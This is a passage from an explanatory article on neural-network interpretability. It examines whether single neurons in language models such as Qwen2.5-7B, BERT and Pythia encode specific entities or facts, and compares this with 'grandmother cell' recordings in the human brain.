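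### The same search applied to grammar

A neuron can also recur across wordings without being related to a fact. Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron procedure to grammatical number in BERT. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, "those" has to be plural because "horses" is. They placed each of 283 pairs of a determiner (this, that, these or those) and a noun in 1,000 different sentences and searched for neurons that promote the right determiner.

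The search found two neurons. It found one, in layer 9, for every pair with "these" or "those", and the other, in layer 10, for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". It found neither for pairs of the opposite number. The procedure needed cutoffs between 62% and 78% for this kind of agreement, which is within the range for facts, and the neurons were in the same top layers.

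Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero. This lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before plural ones. They concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. BERT's accuracy at picking the correct form fell only from 100% to 94.8%, and by less than three percentage points in the other three agreement tests they report.

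If the procedure works as well for "those" as for "Dublin", then finding a few neurons for "Dublin" doesn't show that those neurons store a fact about Ireland. This doesn't prove that the neurons for facts are unimportant, since a model could use single neurons for both grammar and facts. But it does point to a weakness in the search. All the prompts for one determiner-noun pair have the same right answer, so a neuron that promotes that word can pass the filter whatever the sentences are about. The paraphrases about Ireland's capital also share one answer, "Dublin". Adding prompts about another subject with the same answer, such as Oscar Wilde's birthplace, would help identify neurons that promote "Dublin" in general.

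Niu and colleagues also tested Meng and colleagues' editing method, which changes the weights of one MLP block in the middle layers. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Given "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Canada". Another edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Although these experiments didn't compare sets of neurons, they show that a model can respond separately to two prompts that express the same fact to a reader, as the results on rephrasing also suggest.

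### Neurons for a relation

Dai and colleagues found some evidence in BERT that neurons can recur across entities when the relation stays the same. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their writing vectors to zero. For "place of birth", perplexity rose by 107% on prompts with that relation and by 1% on prompts with other relations, so the same 20 neurons evidently matter for the birthplaces of many people. For "work location", the increases were 141% and 10%.

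In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the Llama-2 family for neurons specific to a relation, using a statistical method to select candidates. They deactivated each relation's candidates and compared the effect on facts with that relation to the effect on facts with other relations. They report that many neurons contribute jointly to a relation and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

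Some of the neurons, however, served several relations, including ones that are not closely related, and some worked in more than one language. Deactivating the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's recall of facts with other relations, which suggests that those neurons had been interfering with it.

A relation neuron generalises across entities, rather than across facts about one entity as an entity neuron does. A neuron for the spouse relation would help a model recall the spouses of both Obama and Lincoln, but not necessarily Obama's party. An Obama neuron would help with Obama's spouse and party, but not with Lincoln's spouse. A model could have both kinds of neuron and combine them when it answers a question.

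### Why these findings need not conflict with entity cells

Each of these searches keeps something fixed across its prompts and varies the rest, and the fixed part largely determines what kind of neuron it can find:

| Search | Fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Subject, relation and answer | Wording |
| Niu and colleagues, grammar | Determiner and noun | Rest of the sentence |
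| Liu and colleagues | Relation | Subject and answer |
| Yona and colleagues | Entity | Attribute |

The searches also measure different things. Attribution selects neurons that promote an answer, while the stability score selects neurons that respond to the subject.

Suppose a model has a neuron E in layer 2 that is active at "Obama" and writes a vector that identifies him. Later layers use this vector, together with the rest of the prompt, to predict the next token. At the last position, a neuron M promotes "Michelle" if the prompt is about his wife, and a neuron D promotes "Democratic" if it is about his party. An attribution search at the last position correctly finds M for the first fact and D for the second, so the results don't overlap. A stability search at the name also correctly finds E for both facts.

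The search in BERT only scored neurons at the blank, so it couldn't have found a neuron like E, which acts at the subject's name, however much the answer depended on it. This difference in position also fits the layers where the neurons were found. BERT's knowledge neurons are mostly in its top layers, while the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are almost all in the first six of 28.

This explains how a model could have both a shared entity neuron and little overlap between the neurons used for different facts, but it isn't evidence that any model does. A more direct test is to change neurons at the subject's name and compare the effects on several facts about that subject. Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* series did this for the basketball player Michael Jordan.

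### Hash and lookup

Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. They found that the first two attention layers combine the name's tokens at its last token. MLP blocks 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a vector from which the sport can be read. For athletes with two-token names, a simplified version of the model that used only these five blocks to look up the sport was right 86% of the time.

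They considered two explanations of how the five blocks do this. In the simpler one, called single-step detokenization, many neurons each detect certain names directly from their tokens and output all the facts the model has stored about the person. These neurons would resemble entity neurons, except that each would respond to many names and each name would activate its own combination of neurons. If this explanation is right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan.

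The other explanation, hash and lookup, starts from a problem with adding tokens together. Suppose a "basketball" neuron gives each first name and each surname a score, and becomes active when the total is above zero. It should be active for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan:

Michael + Jordan > 0

Tim + Duncan > 0

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives

(Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan) > 0

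At least one of the two bracketed expressions must be positive, so the neuron is also active for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", even if nobody with that name plays basketball.

Hashing would solve this, because a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs that look random. On this hypothesis, the first few MLP blocks turn each full name into a vector that is nearly unrelated to the vectors for other names, even names that share a token. Neurons in later blocks would then use this vector to look up the person's attributes.

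Under the two-stage hypothesis, lookup neurons would recur across people but not across facts. One might respond to every basketball player, and another to everyone who plays for a Chicago team. Hashing neurons would contribute to all the facts about Jordan, but they would process unknown names the same way as famous ones. The hypothesis does not require any neuron to be both specific to Jordan and useful for every fact about him.

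### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

To test whether facts share neurons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found nine facts about Jordan that Pythia 2.8B could recall, including his sport, his team, the year the NBA drafted him, his shirt number and the film he starred in. The researchers took each neuron in MLP blocks 2 to 6 in turn and replaced its activation at "Jordan" with its average over all 1,500 athletes. They recorded how much this changed the log probability of the right answer for each fact, then correlated these changes across neurons for every pair of facts.

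The correlations were very low, whereas they would be high if the same neurons mattered equally for every fact. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. The researchers took the result as strong evidence against single-step detokenization, or at least against the version in which a neuron writes out all the facts at once.

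It is also the most direct evidence here against an entity neuron for Jordan, though a low correlation alone wouldn't rule one out. If each of the roughly 50,000 neurons changed the two answers by unrelated amounts of about 0.01, and a single Jordan neuron changed both by 1, the correlation would still be only about 0.17. But the researchers also saw no relation between facts in scatter plots of the effects, where a neuron that affected both answers a hundred times as much as a typical one should have stood out.

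The experiment could also have missed an entity neuron in other ways. It left out MLP blocks 0 and 1, which contain 75 of the 200 entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. It replaced activations with averages, which is a milder change than the sign reversal that Yona and colleagues use, and other neurons may compensate for it. It also covered only one athlete in one model.

### The verdict on hash and lookup

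The experiment with nine facts is consistent with hash and lookup, since separate lookup neurons would produce low correlations. Hashing neurons wouldn't necessarily raise the correlations much. If many neurons contribute to the hash, changing one alters it slightly, which could help some lookups and harm others.

Further evidence that the model recognises names in several steps came from a measure of how far a neuron responds to a combination of tokens. The measure takes average activations over four groups of names:

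excess = Michael Jordan − other Jordans − other Michaels + everyone else

A neuron that is active at 1 for Michael Jordan and at 0 for everyone else has an excess of 1. A neuron that adds one unit for "Michael" and one for "Jordan" has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Google DeepMind's team found that, for neurons that directly affect the sport, the neuron's own nonlinearity produced a median of about 23% of the total excess. The names had therefore mostly been combined in earlier neurons.

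The researchers also found a plausible lookup neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, which responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given a baseball player and another athlete, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links", so it is not purely a baseball neuron. It also partly amplifies information about baseball that earlier layers have already written.

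But two other tests contradict the strict version of the hypothesis. Pure hashing would scramble the names, so until the lookup begins, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream should do no better than chance at guessing the sport of an athlete it wasn't trained on. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for known names, even in the earliest blocks.

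A third test was more favourable. If an MLP block merely added up the tokens, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the blocks went 60% to 70% of the way to breaking this equality completely.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the strong form of hash and lookup is false, and that a partial form may be true but is very hard to prove or refute. They thought they had fallen short of their main goal of explaining how the MLP blocks work. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability.

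They also believed that the lookup couldn't be traced to specific neurons or even to a single layer. A neuron for each entity would be easy to interpret but seemed highly inefficient to them. Their view is hard to reconcile with the entity-specific loss of recall that Yona and colleagues report after changing single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The two models may differ, or an entity cell may support some facts about its entity and not others. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their causal checks covered few relations. Repeating the Jordan experiment with nine facts about Obama in Qwen2.5-7B would show whether neuron 10941 matters for all of them.

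## Telling an entity detector from a word detector

Neuron 10941 might detect only the word "Obama", even if it mattered for all nine facts about Barack Obama. Yona and colleagues argue that their entity cells respond to the entity itself, because the search returns the same neuron when they change how the name is written. The rival explanation is that early layers contain many neurons that detect words and short phrases, and a search for steady responses at a name finds those neurons.

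### Neurons that detect tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted token detectors in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each one is either active or exactly zero. The researchers ran the models on over five million tokens of text. They classed a neuron as a token detector if five or fewer tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time, whatever text came before.

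The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors, and most respond to several forms of one word. One responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a leading space, another to "school", "schools" and "schooling", and a third to "he", "him" and "himself". A neuron that responds to several spellings of "Obama" could therefore be an ordinary token detector. Voita and colleagues found the same patterns for pairs and triples of tokens, so a neuron for the pair "Barack Obama" would not be unusual either.

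Token detectors also seem common in other models. The most common type of neuron that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found in GPT-2 responds to one word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates.

A token detector can matter for recall. The "weather" neuron in OPT promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions", and it lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of their own tokens. A detector for "Obama" could write a vector that helps later layers recall his spouse and party. Reversing its sign would then harm recall about Obama, just as reversing an entity detector would.

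Some recent models have a built-in component that works like this. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that takes the last few tokens at each position, treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, and uses only these tokens to choose which stored vectors to retrieve from a table. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state and suppresses the vector if the two don't match. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates open for patterns such as fixed phrases and multi-token names, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15. The table supplies useful information about a name without recording who or what it refers to. It returns the same rows for "in Georgia" whether the text is about the country or the American state.

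### How a model joins the tokens of a name

A detector for a single token can't distinguish Michael Jordan from other people called Jordan. In Qwen3-8B, a later model in the Qwen family, "Barack Obama" and "Michael Jordan" are two tokens each, according to the lists in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026). A neuron at "Jordan" can respond to the full name only if attention has brought in information about "Michael".

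This can begin in the first layer. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2's weights, without running the model, to work out which earlier tokens each attention head in that layer favours. When the current token is "Jackson", one head gives its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". When it is "tarian", another head favours "Liber", the first part of "Libertarian".

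Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the next step in Llama 2-7B by splitting single-token words in two. The pieces "po" and "or" produced nearly the same internal vector as the whole word "poor", but "err" and "or" did not produce the vector for "error". Because both splits end in "or", the researchers could copy parts of the "poor" run into the "error" run at that token and measure how far the result moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying only layer 1's attention output closed 53% of the gap.

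They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Models that use rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, needed one to five layers. Qwen2.5-7B also uses it, so we can't tell from the early position of its entity cells whether they represent an entity or only join the pieces of its name. But Busigin and Pinter only tested words that also exist as single tokens, and they leave open whether names that always have several tokens work the same way.

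In one experiment, they multiplied layer 1's MLP output by factors between 0 and 4. The match with the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They interpret this as evidence against a memory that the model either retrieves or doesn't. The experiment doesn't show how many neurons do the combining, because scaling a vector that came from one neuron could also have a smooth effect.

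Longer names seem to come together from the end. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that copies an internal vector into a new prompt and lets the model describe it. The vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" gave these descriptions in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna:

| Layer | Description generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The country of Wales |
| 4 and 5 | The title "Princess of Wales", for no particular person |
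| 6 | Diana |

This is one example, but *Patchscopes* reports that for most entities the last token's representation gradually incorporates more distant words over the first layers. If Qwen2.5-7B works similarly, a neuron in layer 2 might respond to "Wales" in Diana's title before the model has combined it with "Diana".

### Three entities under other names

Yona and colleagues reran their search with the same templates and altered names. They show one entity for each kind of alteration:

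| Entity | Alteration | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Spelling and phrasing | Layer 2, neuron 10941, for most variants |
| FBI | Acronym and full name | Layer 2, neuron 11955 |
| Paris | Several scripts | Layer 1, neuron 231 |

These matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the search rarely returns the same neuron for different entities. The 200 entities in the main study have 197 different top neurons.

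The evidence that these neurons are not just token detectors varies in strength. A variant such as "President Obama" still ends in "Obama", so a detector for that word would respond to it too. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are stronger evidence because they share no words, and so is "Paris" written in another script, because its tokens are different. A detector for one token, or for a few spellings of one word, could not respond to both forms in either case.

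A neuron that has learned several names for a city could respond to all of them without detecting the city itself. Token detectors in OPT respond to both "he" and "him", and a Qwen neuron might similarly respond to "Paris" and its translations. It could also respond when "Paris" refers to the city in Texas. Testing a neuron on translations can therefore distinguish a token detector from a word detector, but it can't show whether the neuron detects the word or the city in France.

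We also can't tell from three showcased entities how common this robustness is. Yona and colleagues don't report how often it holds across the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B. The FBI isn't on their list of 200, so no published test shows whether neuron 11955 affects recall about it. They consider 131 of the listed neurons trustworthy, because reversing each one reduced recall about its entity without disrupting the model. Repeating the tests with other names for those 131 entities would give a usable rate.

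### Names that end in the same word

The list of top neurons that Yona and colleagues published allows another check. The comparison below is an inference from that list and their templates, and they don't discuss it themselves.

Only four pairs of entities on the list have names that end in the same word. Since every search prompt puts "of" before the name, the last two words of the prompts are also known:

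| Pair | Top neurons | Endings of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Both layer 1, neuron 7726 | "of Japan" and "of Japan" |
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Both layer 2, neuron 17460 | "of Troy" and "of Troy" |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Both layer 2, neuron 10473 | "of Madrid" and "de Madrid" |
| Mexico and New Mexico | Layer 1, neuron 977, and layer 4, neuron 10866 | "of Mexico" and "New Mexico" |

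Three of these four pairs share a top neuron, and none of the other 19,896 possible pairs does. A detector for the last word would produce all three matches. An entity detector could also explain the match for Japan, since the empire was an earlier state of the same country, but the other two are harder to explain that way because Helen is not a city and Atlético de Madrid is a football club.

Mexico and New Mexico are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a neuron that responds only to "Mexico" should rank equally well for both. But a detector for the last two words could explain all four pairs. Those words are identical within the Japan pair and within the Troy pair, and in the Madrid pair the only difference is that "de" is Spanish for "of". Only New Mexico has a different kind of word before the last one.

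The model could still have a neuron for Helen, even though she and Troy share a top neuron. It could rank second, or lie in a later layer where the model has combined "Helen" with "Troy". The trust checks are consistent with this, because the shared neuron passed them for Troy and failed them for Helen. The Madrid neuron passed for both the city and the club, so it apparently matters for recall about both.

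The list also contains names that begin with the same word. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" refer to the same figure, though arguably to different topics. Their top neurons differ, and both passed the checks. We would expect this if the last word determines the result, since the search uses the position of "Islam" for the second name. Muhammad and Muhammad Ali, who are different people, don't share a neuron either.

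The films "Alien" and "Aliens" have different trusted neurons, in layers 3 and 1. Many token detectors in OPT respond to both the singular and the plural of a word, so this difference suggests a more specific kind of detector. Each neuron could detect a film or just an exact spelling.

Some of the top neurons in layer 0 are probably word detectors. Of the 16 entities whose top neuron is in that layer, 12 have multi-word names, including "Confederate States of America" and "Back to the Future". A neuron in layer 0 receives the output of only one attention block, so it probably responds to the end of such a name rather than to the whole name.

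### Titles that are ordinary words

By one count, 15 of the 24 titles that are single ordinary words have trusted neurons, including "Up", "Cars", "Seven" and "Lost". That is close to the rate for the whole list (131 of 200). The first names David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter also have trusted neurons, although the phrase "The reputation of Peter" doesn't specify which Peter.

The trust checks can't show whether such a neuron responds to the film or only to the word. To say who directed *Up*, the model has to process the word "Up" before it can recall anything about the film, so disrupting a word detector could also remove the answer. A more useful test would measure the same neuron on "Prices went up" and "Up the hill they went".

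Ambiguous place names raise a similar problem, because the prompts don't indicate what the name refers to. The neuron for "Georgia" passed the checks, while those for "Jordan" and "Phoenix" failed. Three names are too few to tell whether ambiguity makes a neuron more likely to fail.

### Why the context has to come before the name

Adding context after the name would not help. Consider these two sentences:

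- Georgia borders Armenia.
- Georgia borders Alabama.

A reader can tell from the last word which Georgia is meant. But a token can't attend to later tokens, so every neuron has the same activation at "Georgia" in both sentences. The model can only resolve the ambiguity at later positions.

A fair test has to put the clue before the "Georgia" where activations are recorded. One way is to start the prompt with the clue, as in "In the Caucasus, Georgia" and "In the American South, Georgia". Another is to give the model the whole sentence twice and record activations at the second "Georgia", where attention can reach "Armenia" or "Alabama" in the first copy.

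### How well whole representations separate entities

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this repetition to study whole internal vectors instead of single neurons. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 160,000 English sentences. For each mention of an entity, they took the vector at its last token and reduced it to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels.

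They then measured how well the vectors form one group per entity. Their score combines how many of the vectors near an entity's centre belong to that entity with how many of the entity's vectors lie near its centre. The score is 1 if the groups are perfectly separate. They plotted the score against how ambiguous the names are, and separately against how much an entity's names differ in spelling, and summarised each curve by the area under it.

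In each model's best layer, the area was about 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varied names. (The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one test groups the data by name and the other by entity.) The scores for Llama-2 7B depended strongly on depth:

| Test | Layer 0 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Varied names | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The two Georgias were mixed at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8. So the model distinguishes what a name refers to when earlier text provides the clue, but only after several layers. Across the models, the separation was best about a fifth of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, that would be around layer 5 or 6, just after most of the entity cells. This rough comparison between different models suggests that many of the cells act before the model has fully distinguished what the name refers to.

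Llama-2 7B still struggled with entities that have dissimilar names, scoring only 0.5 on cases such as the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as "Taugrés". Sakata and colleagues also asked the model when organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters, using different names for each organisation. When an organisation's names were similar, the most common answer made up 71% of responses on average, compared with 39% when they were dissimilar (20 organisations in each group).

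If one neuron gave the model access to the same facts under every name, the answers should have been more consistent. Unfamiliar names could also have lowered the figure, and these organisations may be less well known than Obama or Paris. Still, the result makes it risky to extend the findings for three famous entities in Qwen2.5-7B to other entities and models.

Other experiments confirm that the position of the name matters, but they don't show whether the model represents the word or the entity there. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied the internal state at an entity's token from one prompt into another. When the state was copied in early and middle layers, the model answered about the copied entity 90% to 100% of the time. But copying the state at the very start of the network is almost the same as replacing the word, so a high success rate is expected there.

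### How much of a name the last token holds

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can regenerate a complete name from the vector of the name's last token. They gave the model only this vector and a trained vector that serves as an instruction. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models evidently keep more information about the earlier tokens of a name than about those of an arbitrary string. A name's frequency in training text affected the results more than its number of tokens.

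When Phi-2 also had the original text, it reached 93% for names and at most 19% for random sequences. It could copy the name from that text, so the vector didn't have to contain the whole name.

These results support the existence of neurons or groups of neurons that recognise whole names, but they don't show that the model represents the entity a name refers to. The scoring favours the written form, since "New York City" counts as a wrong answer for "NYC". In one example, however, Morand and colleagues' method decoded "Paris" from the nickname in "The City of Lights iconic landmark", where the word "Paris" doesn't appear. A detector for the token "Paris" couldn't explain this, but the model could have learned "City of Lights" as another name for Paris.

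### Controls for the three explanations

Three kinds of neuron could explain the results in Qwen2.5-7B. A token detector responds to the last token or two. A name detector responds to a complete name, and perhaps to several spellings of it, whoever or whatever bears it. An entity detector responds when the text refers to a particular entity. They make different predictions:

| Input | Token detector | Name detector | Entity detector |
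|---|---|---|---|
| "Georgia" after a clue to the country, and after a clue to the state | Responds to both | Responds to both | Responds to one |
| "Jordan" after a clue to the country, and "Michael Jordan" | Responds to both | Responds to one | Responds to one |
| "Phoenix" after a clue to the city, and after a clue to the mythical bird | Responds to both | Responds to both | Responds to one |
| "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" | Responds to one | Responds to both only if it has learned both names | Responds to both |
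| "the 44th president of the United States" | No response | No response | Responds |
| "he" in a passage about Barack Obama | No response | No response | Responds |
| "Michelle Obama" | Responds | No response | No response |
| A made-up name, such as "Tobias Obama" | Responds | No response | No response |
| "up" in "Prices went up", for the neuron found for the film | Responds, if it ignores capitals | No response | No response |

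Yona and colleagues' results mostly concern different names for one entity, as in the FBI row. Their map is also relevant to names that share a last word, but they don't report tests with made-up names, pronouns or ordinary uses of a word. The controls with "Michelle Obama" and "Tobias Obama" would be easy to run and would show whether neuron 10941 needs more than the surname to activate. Those controls can't distinguish a name detector from an entity detector, but the tests with Georgia and Phoenix are meant to.

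These tests should compare activations as well as top-ranked neurons, because neuron 10941 could respond strongly to "Michelle Obama" even if another neuron ranks first for her. An experimenter could divide each response by the neuron's response to "Barack Obama". A partial response to "Tobias Obama" would then suggest that the surname contributes but isn't enough. The "excess" measure from Google DeepMind's work on Michael Jordan would also help, because it subtracts what each part of a name contributes alone.

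Results for descriptions and pronouns are harder to interpret. The model has to recall a fact about Obama to connect "the 44th president of the United States" with him, and a neuron in layer 2 may act too early to use that fact. If an early neuron doesn't respond to a description or pronoun, all three explanations therefore remain possible, but a clear response would be strong evidence for an entity detector. If neuron 10941 responded to Obama's full name, its misspellings and its forms in other scripts, but not to Michelle Obama or to any description of him, the simplest explanation would be that it detects his name.

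## Does the neuron respond to one entity, to related entities, or to many?

A neuron that responded to every form of Obama's name could also respond to Joe Biden, to all American presidents or to thousands of unrelated people. Selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to its own entity than to all others, so measuring it requires recording the neuron's responses to those others. The stability score uses only prompts about one entity, and Yona and colleagues don't report how strongly each entity cell responds to the other 199 entities on their list.

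The map gives some indirect evidence against a neuron that dominates the ranking for every famous name, since no neuron ranks first for more than two of the 200 entities. But if a neuron ranked first for Obama and fifth for Abraham Lincoln, with nearly the same activation for both, the map would list it only under Obama.

### What a list of tested entities can show

Suppose someone ran the missing test and found that neuron 10941 stayed below some threshold for all 199 other entities. Many entities outside the list could still activate it. If a share *p* of all other entities would do so, the chance that none of *N* randomly chosen ones does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest share that the result leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level:

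*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

If the true share were any larger, the experimenter would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no responses.

| Other entities tested, with no response | Upper bound on the share that would activate the neuron | Out of a million entities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 26 | 11% | 109,000 |
| 199 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

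The second row fits the brain cell that responded to one face out of 27. The first row fits Yona and colleagues' case study of neuron 10941, which compares Obama with one control, Donald Trump. The bound applies to causal effects as well as responses. If a neuron affected 95% of all entities, one control picked at random would still have a 5% chance of being unaffected.

All of this assumes that the tested entities are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. Yona and colleagues instead chose the 200 PopQA entities by starting with countries, cities and widely known people, then adding others in order of popularity. At best, a clean result on this list would support the 1.5% bound for other entities of similar fame.

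A random sample is also a poor way to find the entities most likely to activate the neuron. If 20 out of a million entities are closely connected with Obama, a random sample of 199 has only about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. An experimenter therefore needs both a random sample, to measure how many unrelated entities activate the neuron, and a separate list of close associates. PopQA-200 includes six other American presidents, so running neuron 10941 on it would at least show whether the neuron responds to presidents in general, but PopQA-200 doesn't include Joe Biden or Michelle Obama.

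### Cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston

The recordings that inspired the comparison with grandmother cells had the same limitation, as the neuroscientists who made them acknowledged. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture produced a response, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing in a later session. These later sessions averaged about 89 pictures, each shown six times for one second.

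They recorded 993 units. Of these, 343 were single cells, and the rest were combined signals from several cells that they couldn't separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least twice and its firing exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

The best-known unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, out of 87 pictures in the session. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the response matched what the patient thought the pictures showed.

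Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured selectivity with the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the preferred person produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of anything else, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. They classed a unit as invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random groups of pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 passed, and their median area was 0.94.

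That is a high score for a small set of pictures, but it would allow many exceptions in a large one. A neuron with an area of 0.99, like the Halle Berry unit, would respond more strongly to about 1% of other pictures than to a typical picture of its own subject, or about 10,000 out of a million.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues described the code as sparse and explicit, meaning that few cells respond to a given picture and that a small number of cells is enough to identify who is in it. They did not claim that each neuron codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals or to an individual and an object. The sessions were also too short to test more than a tiny fraction of possible pictures, and the researchers had been surprisingly quick to find pictures that made a cell respond, which suggested that each cell responds to more than one class of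 image. In 2008, four of the five researchers published an article titled *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

The argument from speed can be put in rough numbers. Suppose that a unit responds to exactly one of 10,000 things a patient can recognise. A set of 94 pictures would include that thing less than 1% of the time, yet 13% of the units responded to at least one picture. Part of the difference arises because the testing sessions reused pictures that had already produced responses, the researchers chose some pictures after interviewing the patient, and many units combined several cells.

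The Aniston unit later became an example of the problem with untested stimuli. In the 2005 session, it responded to no other person. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of such recordings, it also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Similarly, *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey's pictures and her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark.

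### Estimating how many things a cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned the argument from untested pictures into an estimate. Let *a* be the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. They treated every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing the data, then used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. For a single cell that responds to *r* of *S* pictures, the updated probability of each value is proportional to

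*a*ʳ × (1 − *a*)ˢ⁻ʳ

If the cell responds to none of 100 pictures, there is a 95% probability that *a* is below 2.9%, which is almost the same bound that the earlier formula gives for 100 entities. If it responds to exactly one, the most likely value of *a* is 1%. A perfect grandmother cell would also respond to exactly one if its one picture happened to be in the set. But for a person who can recognise 10,000 things, a value of 1% would mean the cell responds to 100 of them.

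They then analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions, using a version of the method that pools cells recorded together. The average estimate of *a* was 0.54% with a threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with three. Assuming that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, they calculated that at 0.54% each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. Roughly five million neurons would respond to any one object. Waydo and colleagues called this coding "highly sparse (although not grandmother)".

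The estimate could be too high, because electrodes miss silent cells and the pictures showed things familiar to the patients. It also assumes that every cell has the same *a*, which the results don't fully support. With *a* at 0.54%, the model predicts that 15.9 units would respond to 17.9 pictures in a typical session. On average, 7.9 units responded to 16.4 pictures. The number of pictures is close to the prediction, but only half as many units responded, so those units must have responded to more pictures each than the model predicts. A mixture of broad and narrow cells would fit better, and could include a few that respond to almost nothing but one person.

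Collins and Jin (2006) argued in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a code with grandmother cells can be efficient as long as other cells represent the input in a distributed way. If so, a brain or a model could use both one cell per entity and many cells per entity.

The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where nearly all the entity cells lie, have about 114,000 MLP neurons. If the model can recall something about a million people, places and works, it can't have a separate neuron in these layers for each. Either many of these neurons serve several entities, or most entities have no neuron of their own and the model represents them with combinations of neurons. The study's 200 entities are popular, and popular entities may be the most likely to have their own neurons.

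### Person neurons in CLIP

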